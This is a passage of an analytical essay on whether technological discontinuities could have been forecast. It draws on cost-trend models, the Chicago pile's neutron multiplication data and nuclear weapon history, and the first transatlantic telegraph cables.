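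They mainly distinguish changes that build on existing firms' skills from changes that make those skills useless. In the second case, they expected newcomers to enter and established firms to leave. If that is right, the leading firms' past performance is a poor place to look for signs of the change, because other firms are developing it. The evidence is limited, however. According to AcaWiki, the airlines went through no skill-destroying change.

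The pair later studied cement from 1888 to 1980, glass from 1893 to 1980 and minicomputers from 1958 to 1982. A breakthrough set off a period of competing designs, and unless patents prevented it, the industry generally settled on a single standard. The original breakthrough never became that standard, so even someone who recognised it at once would not have known which version of it would.

Sood and Tellis, two marketing researchers, found that performance itself improves in spurts, with many periods of no improvement in between. In electric lighting, for example, one technology they studied was the gas-discharge lamp, which passes a current through a gas. These lamps stopped improving for many years and lost their lead to arc-discharge lamps, which got better every few years. After almost 20 years, a large improvement put gas-discharge lamps ahead again.

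A spurt like this is not necessarily a discontinuity, because AI Impacts counts how many years of progress at the earlier rate it represents, then subtracts the years that passed. After a 20-year pause, gas-discharge lamps would have had to gain at least 30 years' worth of earlier progress to count even as a moderate discontinuity. A survey done this way would leave out many steps, although their timing would be just as hard to predict. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) presents a forecasting model built around these steps, Step And Wait, and compares it with popular rules such as Moore's law, by which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

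The lamps also show that a technology gaining on an older rival won't necessarily take the lead, because the older one may still improve. But a rival that starts out behind gives observers some notice. Sempere mentions the MOSFET, a type of transistor that was worse than the existing type in its first years and later became much better for making small circuits.

### How far ahead prices can be forecast

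Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested extrapolation by forecasting technologies' costs as if from past dates and comparing the forecasts with the actual costs. They gathered cost data on 66 technologies, chosen mainly because data existed, and kept the 53 whose costs were clearly falling. Most of the 53 are chemicals, and the rest include transistors, solar panels, cars, milk and beer. The 13 they dropped include crude oil and nuclear electricity.

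Their model treats the logarithm of the price as a random walk with drift. Each year's value equals the previous year's, plus a constant, plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

The constant μ is the drift, the technology's usual rate of improvement. The shock n(t) is permanent, so after a bad year for solar panels, the model does not predict a return to the old trend line. To forecast, Farmer and Lafond averaged the yearly changes over the last few years, usually five, and projected that average forward from the current price.

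Errors grow with distance for two reasons. Shocks accumulate, and the estimate of the drift is itself slightly wrong, which matters more each year. In the simplest version of the model, the expected squared error is proportional to

τ + τ²/m

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from the shocks and the second from the wrong drift. With five changes, the two are equal at five years. At 20 years, the second is four times as large as the first.

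Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts, looking up to 20 years ahead. The errors grew at about the rate the formula gives, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as the simplest version predicts. The model fitted well once they allowed one year's shock to carry over partly into the next. Progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast at longer distances, though this is statistically significant only beyond 11 years. Jumps would have made progress faster than forecast.

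Solar panels show what this means in practice. Their price had been falling by about 10% a year since 1980 and stood at $0.82 per watt in 2013. Putting the published estimates for solar into the model gives these forecasts:

| Years after 2013 | Middle forecast per watt | Range with about a 95% chance of being right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.74 | $0.55 to $1.01 |
| 5 | $0.50 | $0.19 to $1.28 |
| 10 | $0.30 | $0.07 to $1.29 |
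| 17 | $0.15 | $0.02 to $1.18 |

Farmer and Lafond put the chance that solar panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013 at about 5%. So the trend helps predict the direction of the price even 17 years ahead, but the highest price in their forecast range is about 60 times the lowest.

They also work out the chance that one technology will undercut another, which is the same problem as dating when a rival takes a record. Their example is a competitor that costs a third as much as solar panels in 2013 and does not get cheaper on average. If its price stays fixed, solar has an even chance of being cheaper after 11 years. There is about one chance in four that solar is cheaper after seven years, and about one in four that it is still more expensive after 18. The crossing date was exact in the invented example of ships and aircraft, where both trends were perfectly straight, but with the ordinary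 noise in solar prices, a forecaster who has both trends right can still miss the date by several years in either direction.

Some of the 53 series contain breaks in trend, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that these are not large or common enough to ruin the forecasts. They also found little evidence that extreme errors are more frequent than a bell curve implies. Technologies that improve faster have larger shocks, but the shocks remain small when measured in years of progress. Transistor prices fell by about 0.50 a year on the logarithmic scale, and a typical shock was 0.24, or about half a year's progress. A ten-year discontinuity in transistor prices would have required 11 years' progress in a single year, which would have cut the price to about 1/245 of its previous level.

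Their table of estimates also limits how large any hidden jump could be, because one extreme year raises the standard deviation of the whole series. None of the 53 series could contain a jump equal to 100 years of progress at that technology's average rate. The limit is highest for primary aluminium, which improved slowly and unevenly, but even there it is only a few decades.

### Improvement before anything is on sale

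Price data begin only once a technology is on sale, so they miss any earlier improvement. In *Rapid improvements with no commercial production*, Funk and Magee (2015) found 13 technologies whose cost and performance improved significantly with no commercial production. Economists often attribute falling costs to cumulative production, since firms learn by making more units, but that explanation would predict little improvement in these technologies. The gains came from deliberate research, through new materials, changes to manufacturing processes and smaller features. Funk attributes most of the rapid improvements to new materials in *What Does Innovation Today Tell Us About the US Economy Tomorrow?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology.

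For those 13 technologies, a rival trend existed before they reached the market, and people who followed the research could have seen it when buyers could not. The study does not show how often this happens, because it selected technologies that had improved. An observer at the time would also have had to tell these technologies apart from unsuccessful laboratory projects.

### Why prices stay smooth where records jump

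The frequency estimates look far apart at first:

| Study | Cases | Share with a large jump | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts | 38 trends, many of them nominated as likely jumps | 32% | 0.1% in the average trend, 0.02% with all years pooled |
| Sempere, his own grading | 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list | 24% | about 1%, among those that jumped |
| Sempere, converted to the AI Impacts standard | The same 50 | 8 to 10% | about 0.1% |
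| Farmer and Lafond | 53 falling cost series | None | None in about 1,000 years of data |

But the absence of large jumps in the cost data is weak evidence against the other figures. Most of the 53 series are short, often 15 or 20 years, and together they contain only about 1,000 yearly values. At a rate of 0.1% a year, one would expect a single large jump in that much data, and the chance of finding none would be more than one in three. At 0.02%, it would be about 80%. The cost data do rule out Sempere's 1% as a rate for technologies in general, but he did not claim that it was one.

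There are also reasons to expect fewer jumps in prices. A single ship or bridge can set a record for size, but a yearly average price reflects many factories and buyers, so one unusual product hardly moves it. And a price series normally follows one technology from an early sale onwards. The series for transistors, for example, leaves out the vacuum tubes they replaced, so it can't show a jump from one to the other.

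Thresholds matter here as well. The price of coal has shown no long-term trend over the past 150 years. If buyers can switch to solar panels as soon as they are cheaper than coal, the price of the cheapest option stays level until that point and then begins to fall, with no sudden drop. The hypothetical speed record open to any aircraft also had no sudden jump.

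## Did any trend foreshadow nuclear weapons?

The atomic bomb's jump in explosive power per unit of weight was the largest robust discontinuity in the AI Impacts survey, but the first bombs may not have delivered more explosive power per dollar than earlier explosives.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by power per unit of weight, with TNT set at 1. Hexanitrobenzene, the strongest chemical explosive before 1945, scores about 2, while Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki, scores about 4,500. The record had doubled only about twice since gunpowder. Fat Man added another eleven doublings, which would have taken some 7,000 years at the earlier rate.

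No reasonable curve makes the jump to nuclear weapons small. A straight line puts it at more than 3,000 years of progress at the earlier rate, and so does an exponential that ignores gunpowder. The comparison slightly favours the chemical explosives, because it counts the weight of the whole atomic bomb but only the weight of the explosive for the chemical ones. The list leaves out many explosives between 800 and 1942, but the researchers checked that none was stronger than hexanitrobenzene.

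### Why the record gave no hint

Chemical explosives release energy by rearranging the electrons that bind atoms to each other, while nuclear weapons release it from atomic nuclei. *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (Grace, 2015) lists the energy per kilogram of various materials. TNT holds 4.6 megajoules, and compressed hydrogen, the most energetic chemical fuel on the list, holds 142. The next entry is the radioactive decay of tritium, a form of hydrogen, at about 580,000 megajoules. Uranium fission gives about 80 million.

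The history of explosives could not have foreshadowed the nuclear bomb. Even an explosive that held as much energy as hydrogen would have been only about 31 times as strong as TNT. Better chemistry could have produced stronger explosives sooner, but none anywhere near 4,500 times as strong as TNT, as the bomb was.

Nuclear physics did give a rough size for the jump in advance. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official 1945 account, reports that by the end of 1941 physicists thought a kilogram of uranium-235, the rare kind of uranium that splits most readily, might explode with the force of 2,000 tons of TNT. That is two million times the force of the same weight of TNT. A complete bomb is far less powerful for its weight because most of that weight is not nuclear material, but the estimate showed that any bomb that worked properly would far exceed the old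 record.

### Could the first bomb have been a weak one?

A technology with far more potential than its rival doesn't have to start far ahead of it. Grace gives the example of cars with turbojet engines, which can go much faster than cars with ordinary engines. The first ones to take the speed record beat it only narrowly and then kept improving. In principle, the first nuclear weapons could also have been no stronger than a good chemical bomb.

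Grace argued that weak nuclear weapons could not have come before powerful ones. A nuclear explosion needs a minimum amount of material, the critical mass, to sustain a chain reaction. In her view, even if people had known about nuclear reactions for centuries and spent a little on weapons every year, their first nuclear weapons would have been powerful.

The first commenter on her post disagreed. Nuclear weapons can be almost arbitrarily weak, the commenter wrote, and some fizzle, blowing themselves apart before releasing much energy. One North Korean test was so small that outsiders could not tell whether it was a failed nuclear device or a pile of ordinary explosives. The United States later built the Davy Crockett, with a yield of only about 10 tons of TNT. If nobody made a weak bomb before 1945, the commenter suggested, that may be because a full-strength one was not much harder to make,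 uranium and plutonium were extremely scarce, and the army wanted a powerful weapon.

A respondent conceded part of this but pointed out that the record is about power per unit of weight, and by that measure the Davy Crockett looks much more like other nuclear weapons. A bomb that powerful would have had to weigh about five tons to do no better than hexanitrobenzene. The respondent also asked whether a weak bomb would have been much easier to make in 1945. If it had cost as much as a strong one, nobody would have had a reason to build it. Nobody in the thread settled this question.

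The answer matters less for the explosives record, though, because even a bomb that fizzled could have been far ahead of the old trend. Fat Man's score of 4,500 and its force of roughly 20,000 tons of TNT imply a weight of about 4.4 tons. If a bomb of that weight had fizzled at 1,000 tons, it would still have been about 225 times as strong as TNT by weight, more than 4,000 years ahead of the trend. It would have had to fizzle at about 10 tons, one two-thousandth of Fat Man's force, to land near the trend line.

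### Power for money

AI Impacts also estimated what explosive power cost, in 2014 dollars.

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, "1920" | $5,600 |
| TNT, "1920" | $10,500 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, cost of making one more | $16,800 |
| Atomic bombs to 1946, with a share of the whole project's cost | $111,000 |
| Planned American nuclear weapons, 2013 | $400 |

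On these figures, the first atomic bombs were somewhat more expensive than TNT for the same blast, or about ten times as expensive with development costs included. The large gain in cost-effectiveness came later, and the 2013 figure is very approximate because some of the planned weapons were probably refurbished old ones.

The numbers for the 1940s are shaky too. The $16,800 rests on an anecdote in which an admiral asked the pilot, just before the Nagasaki flight, whether he knew what the bomb cost, and the pilot answered, "About $25 million." The TNT price covers only the explosive, while the price of the atomic bomb covers the whole weapon, so a fair comparison would make conventional bombs more expensive. AI Impacts labels the TNT price "1920", but it comes from hearings on a 1918 spending bill. A dollar bought more in 1918 than in 1920, so the price in today's money should probably be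 higher.

The estimate of $111,000 a ton is probably too low. AI Impacts divides a project cost of $20 billion by nine bombs of 20,000 tons each, and treats the $20 billion as 2014 dollars. But the figure comes from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, which gives it in 1996 dollars. The same AI Impacts page has an estimate of $26 billion in 2014 dollars, which would make the average about $144,000 a ton.

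None of these errors could hide a gain in explosive power per dollar close to the 4,500-fold gain per unit of weight. It is harder to tell whether there was a discontinuity in cost, because AI Impacts found no earlier series of explosives prices. It concludes only that the bombs were probably not surprisingly cheap.

The project's total cost is better established. Grace's 2015 post puts it at a "nominal $19Bn", or roughly 1% of American GDP in 1943. The percentage is about right, but the dollar figure is ten times too high. Brookings gives a cost of $1.89 billion in the dollars of the time, up to the end of 1945, and Moneyzine's *How Much Did the Manhattan Project Cost?* gives American GDP in 1943 as $203 billion. Grace's figure is close to the totals in later dollars, so it may be an inflation-adjusted total mislabeled as nominal.

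It was still an enormous sum for a weapon that did not yet exist. Up to August 1945, the project cost nearly two-thirds as much as all the bombs, mines and grenades that the United States bought from 1942 to 1945. Grace offers two explanations. One is that weaker nuclear bombs were not available, just as someone who wants a small tube of toothpaste may buy a bucket if shops sell nothing smaller. The other is that the bomb offered so much explosive power for the money that a country at war would pay a great deal extra to have it sooner, until that power cost about as much as it did from ordinary weapons. Both explanations, which she calls speculative, fit AI Impacts' theory of why value for money need not jump at a threshold.

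If that theory is right, the spending was a warning sign. It rose in steps. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) reports that the US Navy gave Columbia University $1,500 for neutron research after a meeting in March 1939. A government committee spent $6,000 that autumn on graphite and other supplies. In July 1940 officials authorised a budget of $140,000, and from that autumn until the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 they awarded contracts for about $300,000. The $1.89 billion was spent after that. Very few people could see these accounts at the time.

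### Counting neutrons

The trend that did lead towards the bomb came from work on heaps of uranium and graphite, which physicists called piles. When a neutron hits a nucleus of uranium-235, the nucleus can split and release two or three more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Graphite slows the neutrons, which makes them much more likely to cause this splitting, called fission. But many neutrons escape from the pile, and other atoms absorb many more.

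The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. In Smyth's example, if 100 neutrons lead to 105 new ones, k is 1.05 and the chain reaction keeps itself going. If they lead to 99, k is 0.99 and the reaction dies out. A pile is critical when k is exactly 1.

A pile multiplies neutrons even when k is below 1. One neutron from outside leads to k neutrons on average, those lead to k² more, then k³, and so on. The total is

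S = 1 + k + k² + k³ + …

Multiplying this sum by k gives the same sum without its first term, so kS = S − 1, and therefore

S = 1/(1 − k)

| k | Total neutrons for each one put in, 1/(1 − k) | Reciprocal of the total, 1 − k |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.001 |

Suppose that k starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.01 a week. In the first week the total goes from 10 to about 11. In the ninth week it goes from 50 to 100, and in the tenth it no longer has a limit. On a graph of the total, not much seems to happen for two months, and then the line shoots up. The reciprocal of the total falls in a straight line, by 0.01 a week, and reaches zero in week ten. Somebody plotting the reciprocal could work out that date after two or three weeks.

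### Raising k from pile to pile

The value of k depends on a pile's materials and size, since a larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through the sides. Enrico Fermi, who led the work at Columbia and then at Chicago, separated the effect of the materials from that of size. His group built fairly small piles, put a neutron source at the bottom and measured how quickly the neutrons thinned out higher up. From that they calculated what k would be in an infinitely large pile made in the same way. A big enough pile would sustain a reaction only if this number was above 1.

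These are some of the values they found, as Smyth and Reed report them.

| Date | Change in the pile | k for infinite size |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 1941 | Commercial uranium oxide in iron cans | 0.87 |
| Spring 1942 | Pressed lumps of oxide, heated to drive out moisture, without the cans | 0.918 |
| May 1942 | Oxide with less than 1% impurities, down from 2 to 5% | about 0.98 |
| July 1942 | Oxide purified with ether | 1.007 |
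| Summer 1942 | A different oxide of uranium | 1.014 |
| November 1942 | Some layers of uranium metal | 1.039 |

In autumn 1941, this was not yet a trend that anyone could have extended. Smyth writes that everyone agreed purer materials and better arrangements would raise k, but nobody could be certain of getting it above 1. Removing impurities helps only until they are gone, and extrapolating from past results could not show whether perfectly pure materials would give 0.98 or 1.05, because that depended on the properties of uranium and graphite.

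The physicists could predict the rise in k because they knew what was absorbing the neutrons. For the pile with a k of 0.87, they estimated the losses from the iron cans and from impurities in the oxide at a few percent each. On 1 July 1942, before any pile had given a value above 1, Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Chicago project, forecast 1.04 to 1.05 for highly purified materials with the air pumped out. That was about right. The best oxide reached 1.039, with no mention of a vacuum, and Fermi later calculated an average of about 1.054 for the pile that first went critical, which also contained some metal.

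German physicists started from the same published discoveries and reached a different conclusion. In January 1941, Walther Bothe measured how far neutrons travel in graphite before being absorbed. He got about 35 centimetres, when the correct figure is about 50, perhaps because his graphite contained traces of boron and cadmium. The Germans gave up on graphite for slowing neutrons and relied on heavy water, which came from Norway and was always in short supply. Their piles improved too. In May 1942, one in Leipzig gave out more neutrons than its source put in, but it blew up in June when hydrogen ignited. Werner Heisenberg and his colleague Robert Döpel estimated that a chain reaction would need about five tons of heavy water. The last German pile, in April 1945, had one and a half tons and never became critical.

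In June 1942, a month before the neutron multiplication factor k passed 1 in Chicago, Heisenberg told the German munitions minister that Germany could not produce a bomb because it had no way to separate uranium-235 on a large scale.

### Fifty-six layers

By the autumn of 1942, Fermi's group had enough good material to build a pile that might sustain a chain reaction. They began on 16 November in a squash court at the University of Chicago, stacking layers of graphite bricks with lumps of uranium in every other layer. Two teams worked twelve-hour shifts and normally laid two layers a shift.

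Every night they left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile. Neutrons made it radioactive, and in the morning they measured how much. This neutron count rose as the pile grew, but a rising count is hard to read, as the formula shows. So Fermi plotted a version of the reciprocal. If the materials had a k of exactly 1 at infinite size, the count at the centre would grow with the square of the pile's radius, and the radius squared divided by the count would stay constant. If k at infinite size was above 1, the ratio would fall, and it would reach zero at the layer where the pile became critical. Fermi (1952), in *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction*, a report that officials kept secret until November 1951, gives these measurements among others:

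| Layer | Neutron count (per minute) | Radius squared divided by count |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 29 | 221 | 229 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

The count rose nearly 300-fold, and half of the increase came in the last few layers. The ratio fell in nearly a straight line. A line through the values for layers 15 and 29 reaches zero at about layer 49. A line through layers 36 and 45 reaches it at layer 53, and one through layers 51 and 54 at layer 56, which is where Fermi put the critical point. The forecast moved later because the curve flattened a little. Even at layer 29, halfway up, an extrapolation would have been only seven layers off, with about a week of building left.

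The plot was more accurate than the group's earlier calculations. They had planned a full sphere, but according to Smyth the pile became critical at three-quarters of the height their most cautious estimates called for. Fermi traced the error to the small test piles, which had made k look 0.003 or 0.004 lower than it was. Near the threshold, a tiny error in k causes a large error in the estimated size of the pile needed.

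On 1 December the builders laid the last layer. According to Atomic Archive's *Computations Forecast Success*, Walter Zinn and Herbert Anderson, the two physicists in charge of the shifts, took measurements and were certain that the pile would sustain a chain reaction once they withdrew the control rods. It did so on the afternoon of 2 December. With all the rods out, k was about 1.0006, and the number of neutrons doubled roughly every minute. Fermi let the power reach half a watt.

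### From a pile to a bomb

The Chicago pile's first half watt was not a jump in explosive power, and the bomb was still two years and seven months away. Piles mattered because they turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, which can also fuel a bomb. Their power climbed quickly. The Chicago pile reached 200 watts on 12 December. A pile at Oak Ridge in Tennessee ran at 4 million watts by July 1944, and by March 1945 three piles at Hanford in Washington State were each running at 250 million. This was also an enabling trend, but it included a surprise when the first Hanford pile nearly stalled at startup because xenon, a gas that fission produces, absorbed too many neutrons.

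The plots of k had little bearing on the Hiroshima bomb, which used uranium-235 that American plants had separated from ordinary uranium. The enabling trend for that bomb was the amount of uranium-235 that anyone could separate, which started far below what a bomb needed. In December 1941, the physicist Ernest Lawrence reported that he could collect a microgram an hour. At that rate, a kilogram would have taken more than 100,000 years.

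The people running the project nevertheless dated the bomb well. In November 1941, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences under Compton estimated that bombs might be available in quantity within three or four years. The attack on Hiroshima came about three years and nine months later. In December 1941, Compton set out a timetable for plutonium, and Reed's account makes it possible to check it:

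| Compton's target | Date he gave | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Chain reaction | 1 October 1942 | 2 December 1942 |
| Pilot plant for plutonium | 1 October 1943 | Oak Ridge pile started on 4 November 1943 |
| Usable quantities of plutonium | 31 December 1944 | Hanford began shipments in February 1945 |

Every step came one or two months later than predicted. The schedule was this accurate partly because a government at war was determined to meet it, so it is not the same as an outside prediction. The cost forecast was much worse. The committee expected $80 million to $130 million, and the project cost 15 to 24 times that.

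### Who had notice

Physicists had long disagreed about whether anyone could release the energy in atoms, with Ernest Rutherford doubtful and Leo Szilard hopeful, but the evidence was in print from early 1939. German chemists discovered fission at the end of 1938, and on 18 March 1939 *Nature* published an experiment from Paris in which uranium gave out more neutrons than went in. The first atomic test came six years and four months later, on 16 July 1945.

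By 1939 a bomb was known to be conceivable, and newspapers discussed the idea, but there was not yet good reason to think one was likely. By early 1940, physicists knew that only uranium-235 splits readily, that it makes up just 0.7% of natural uranium, and that separating it would be extremely hard. Reed thinks that in 1940 a bomb any time soon looked more like science fiction than engineering. The possibility of making plutonium in a pile emerged only around the middle of that year. For American officials, it is better to count the notice from the committee's forecast of November 1941, three years and eight months before the test. Fermi's group had three years' notice that the plutonium route would work, counting from when it first achieved a neutron multiplication factor (k) above 1.

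By then the public could no longer follow the research. Szilard had tried to stop publication early in 1939, before most of the important results existed. *Scientists with a secret* (Physics Today, 1976), by the historian Spencer Weart, describes how Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the Paris group, about withholding results on chain reactions. Joliot's group published anyway, and in April the *Physical Review* printed the Columbia experiments along with a paper by Szilard himself. More than a year passed before physicists censored themselves fairly completely.

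Governments then took over censorship. TIME reported during the war that the National Academy of Sciences had announced "voluntary censorship" of American scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it was appearing once a month instead of twice. In June 1943, the US Office of Censorship asked 2,000 daily newspapers, 11,000 weeklies and every radio station not to mention atomic energy or fission, according to the New York Review of Science Fiction's *Beyond "Deadline"* (2017). The army did not ask for the release of withheld research until spring 1946, according to APS News (2024).

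### What Flerov read in the silence

The disappearance of fission papers from journals was itself a clue. Georgy Flerov, a Soviet physicist, had discovered with Konstantin Petrzhak in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split on their own. While serving in the Red Army, he saw some recent foreign physics journals and noticed that those from the United States, Britain and Germany no longer mentioned fission. He concluded that the work had become secret, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin. A letter printed in Physics Today's *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs* describes these events.

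Flerov's inference was good, but Moscow already had other warnings. In February 1941, another Soviet physicist, V. A. Maslov, had written to the defence commissar that recent papers, most of them foreign, pointed to a possible chain reaction (Maslov 1941, *About Necessity to Organize Activities in the Use of Atomic Energy*). Maslov could still draw on published research. According to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, Soviet spies reported shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941 that Britain and the United States were working on a fission weapon. Before that, Soviet officials had assumed that nobody could build one in the foreseeable future.

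The silence in the journals was a clue that governments were taking fission seriously, but it gave no indication of how far anyone had got, which a forecaster would have needed to know to predict a date. When Flerov wrote, Fermi's best k was still below 1. German journals had also gone quiet, though the German project never achieved a chain reaction.

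## Could the jumps in speed across the Atlantic have been forecast?

Fermi's group could forecast when their pile would become critical because they knew the value k had to reach. For four of the ten large robust jumps in the AI Impacts survey, the threshold was the width of the Atlantic, which was also known in advance. Telegraph cables spanned the ocean in 1858 and again in 1866, an aircraft first crossed it nonstop in 1919, and a missile with the range to cross it first flew in 1957. Each new technology was already faster than the record holder before it could cross the ocean, so the record jumped by its whole lead at once.

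Grace asks how common this pattern is, and these four jumps can't settle that. They come from three measures (the speed of passengers, short messages and military payloads) that all depended on the same ships until a rival technology arrived. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* says the researchers expected a jump to be more likely in such a narrow measure, because it leaves out technologies that work only on land or over short distances. The four cases are more useful for showing what someone watching the wires, aircraft and rockets could have forecast.

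### Cables before the Atlantic

The telegraph was far faster than a ship from the start, so only its range mattered. A Victorian article on Dickens Journals Online, an archive of Charles Dickens's magazines, says that engineers first tried land lines on a working scale in 1839, had great difficulty over even twenty miles, and needed several years to get reliable service over a hundred. Sea cables started later and grew faster. The Atlantic Cable website's *Cable Timeline* gives these lengths in nautical miles:

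| Year | Route | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1850 | England to France | 25 | Broke soon after laying |
| 1851 | England to France | 25½ | Still in use when the British Post Office took it over in 1890 |
| 1853 | England to Holland | 119 | Followed by three more like it |
| 1855 | Varna to the Crimea, across the Black Sea | 310 | Carried messages during the Crimean War |
| 1857 | Sardinia to Malta to Corfu | 700, with a stop at Malta | Failed in 1859 and 1861 |
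| 1858 | Ireland to Newfoundland | 2,200 | Worked for about three weeks |

The length of the longest undersea telegraph cable grew twelvefold between 1851 and 1855, doubling about every 13 months. An exponential curve through the cables of 1851, 1853 and 1855 reaches 2,200 nautical miles at the start of 1858, the year a cable first crossed the Atlantic. A straight line through the same three cables reaches that length in about 1882.

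The exponential succeeded partly by luck. It rests on only three points, and the last is doubtful because the Black Sea line had armour only near the shore and so was hardly a true cable. But cables really were getting longer, and faster than people expected. In 1854 the longest was 123 nautical miles, and according to the Atlantic Cable website the 300 miles across the Black Sea seemed "inconceivable", but the British laid that line the next year.

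The bigger problem for forecasting is that many cables failed after they were laid. According to Dickens Journals Online, little more than 3,000 of the 11,364 miles of sea cable laid by April 1861 were working. The failures included the Atlantic cable, the 3,499-mile line from Suez to India and the Sardinia to Corfu line, all in deep water. The article attributes the failures to over-confidence after the first successful Channel cable, which it calls "a fortunate accident". Speculators then used much the same design in seas where it could not last. A forecaster who counted only the long cables that survived would have had almost no data to extrapolate from.

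### A public plan that few people believed

The promoters announced the 1858 jump well in advance. *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson, and the First Atlantic Cable*, a historical study, traces the project to early 1854, when Cyrus Field, a New York paper merchant, heard about a scheme to speed up the news from Europe. Steamships took about ten days to carry urgent news from England to New York. Stopping at Halifax, Nova Scotia, and telegraphing the news ahead could save a day or two, and the scheme would save another day or more by extending the wires to Newfoundland. Field looked at a globe and asked why the line should stop there instead of crossing the Atlantic.

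Anyone who tracked how long news took to get from London to New York, and not only how long ships took to cross the ocean, could have seen the time fall gradually as telegraph lines extended from the American end. This trend had a limit, because the lines could cover only about a third of the route before they reached the sea.

In November 1856, Field's company published a prospectus promising a working cable by the following summer and a return of more than 40% a year. Investors bought all the shares within a few weeks. Many other people doubted that anybody could lay a cable in such deep water. Later accounts disagree about whether anyone had already done so. *Wildman Whitehouse, William Thomson* describes the water as deeper than any that cable-layers had attempted, while American Heritage says that cables already lay as deep. Isambard Kingdom Brunel reportedly thought the job would cost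 £2 million, which was very close to the eventual total, when the company had raised £350,000.

The transatlantic telegraph cable snapped twice in August 1857 and three more times in June 1858. The next attempt succeeded on 5 August 1858, which surprised almost everyone. By then the public had known about the plan for 21 months, but had reasonable grounds to expect it to fail. The cable stopped working within weeks.

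### How slow would the signals be?

Even a cable that held might have been too slow to use. A long cable spreads out each electrical pulse, so pulses sent too quickly run together at the far end. Engineers called this retardation. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, argued that for a given thickness of wire and insulation, the delay grows with the square of the cable's length. Doubling the length doubles both the wire's resistance and the charge needed to fill it, and the delay depends on the two multiplied together.

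In 1855 he applied this to the Black Sea line, which carried no more than about five words a minute. A cable across the Atlantic would be six times as long, so its retardation should be 36 times as great. To match the Black Sea line, it would have to be six times as thick and use 36 times as much copper and insulation per mile.

Wildman Whitehouse, a surgeon who had taken up electrical experiments and later ran the company's electrical department, tested Thomson's rule on long cables awaiting shipment and called it "a fiction of the schools". He measured delays of 0.08 seconds through 83 miles of wire, 0.79 seconds through 498 miles and 1.42 seconds through 1,020 miles. Under the rule, the delay through 1,020 miles should have been about four times the delay through 498 miles, but it was less than twice as long. Doubling the length also cut the number of pulses he could send only from 350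 to 270, when the rule implied fewer than 90.

Thomson replied that Whitehouse had not measured quite what the theory described. The results depended on the batteries, the instruments and how the operator sent the pulses. Whitehouse had also treated three separately insulated wires as if they were one thick wire. But Thomson had to qualify his own earlier statement that a cable six times as long would be 36 times as slow.

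The first working Atlantic cable provided a rough test. Thomson's simple scaling gives a speed of five words a minute divided by 36, or about 0.14, so a 98-word message should have taken about 12 hours. It took 16. The agreement is closer than the method justifies, because the Atlantic cable had a different conductor and its insulation was failing. A year earlier, with 2,500 miles of the cable still aboard the ships, operators had sent twenty words in sixteen minutes. This was about nine times the predicted speed, but still far below the ten words a minute that Samuel Morse, one of the project's supporters, had promised.

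The argument over signal retardation mattered little to the size of the jump. AI Impacts measures the time to deliver a message of 140 characters, about 24 words. Even at the speed of the failing 1858 cable, that took about four hours, compared with about nine days by fast steamship. Retardation decided whether the company could make money, but any working cable would have broken the speed record.

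### The cable of 1866

The first cable cost £462,000 and carried 400 messages containing 4,359 words, or roughly £106 a word. But it showed that signals could cross the ocean, so the second jump, of 1,335 years, was the easier of the two to foresee.

Engineers had rushed to lay the first cable. Before the second, the British government set up a committee on submarine cables, which took evidence from 42 witnesses. By the mid-1860s, Thomson and the leading telegraph engineers had agreed on standard ways of measuring electrical resistance and checking the quality of a cable. Companies were also getting far more practice laying cable. *1863 Submarine Telegraphy*, a page on the British industrial history website Grace's Guide, reproduces a newspaper estimate that ships had laid about 15,000 miles of cable by early 1863, up from about 2,500 by the end of 1857.

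The eight-year delay had more to do with money. Investors lost confidence after 1858, and Field could not raise enough capital until 1864. In July 1865 a cable broke and sank after the *Great Eastern* had laid over a thousand miles of it, and the same ship completed the next one in 1866. A forecaster in 1860 could have been nearly certain of the jump's approximate size but unable to date it. Grace thinks Field's persistence alone may have shifted the date by years.

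### Engines and gliders before 1903

For aircraft, people first had to find out whether a heavy machine could fly. Distance, the obvious measure of progress, would not have helped them forecast this. Otto Lilienthal, a German engineer, glided up to about 250 metres in the 1890s. The Wright brothers' best glide of 1902 covered about 190 metres, and their longest powered flight on 17 December 1903 covered 260. The Wrights had improved their control of the machine and added an engine.

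In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that progress in engines determined when powered flight arrived. He compares the power per kilogram of successive engines with that of bird muscle and finds that powered flight came at about the time engines caught up. In his view, the Wrights' insight and experiments explain why they were first, but not why flight arrived in that decade. If they had failed, engines would have kept getting lighter, and eventually a clumsy design would have flown.

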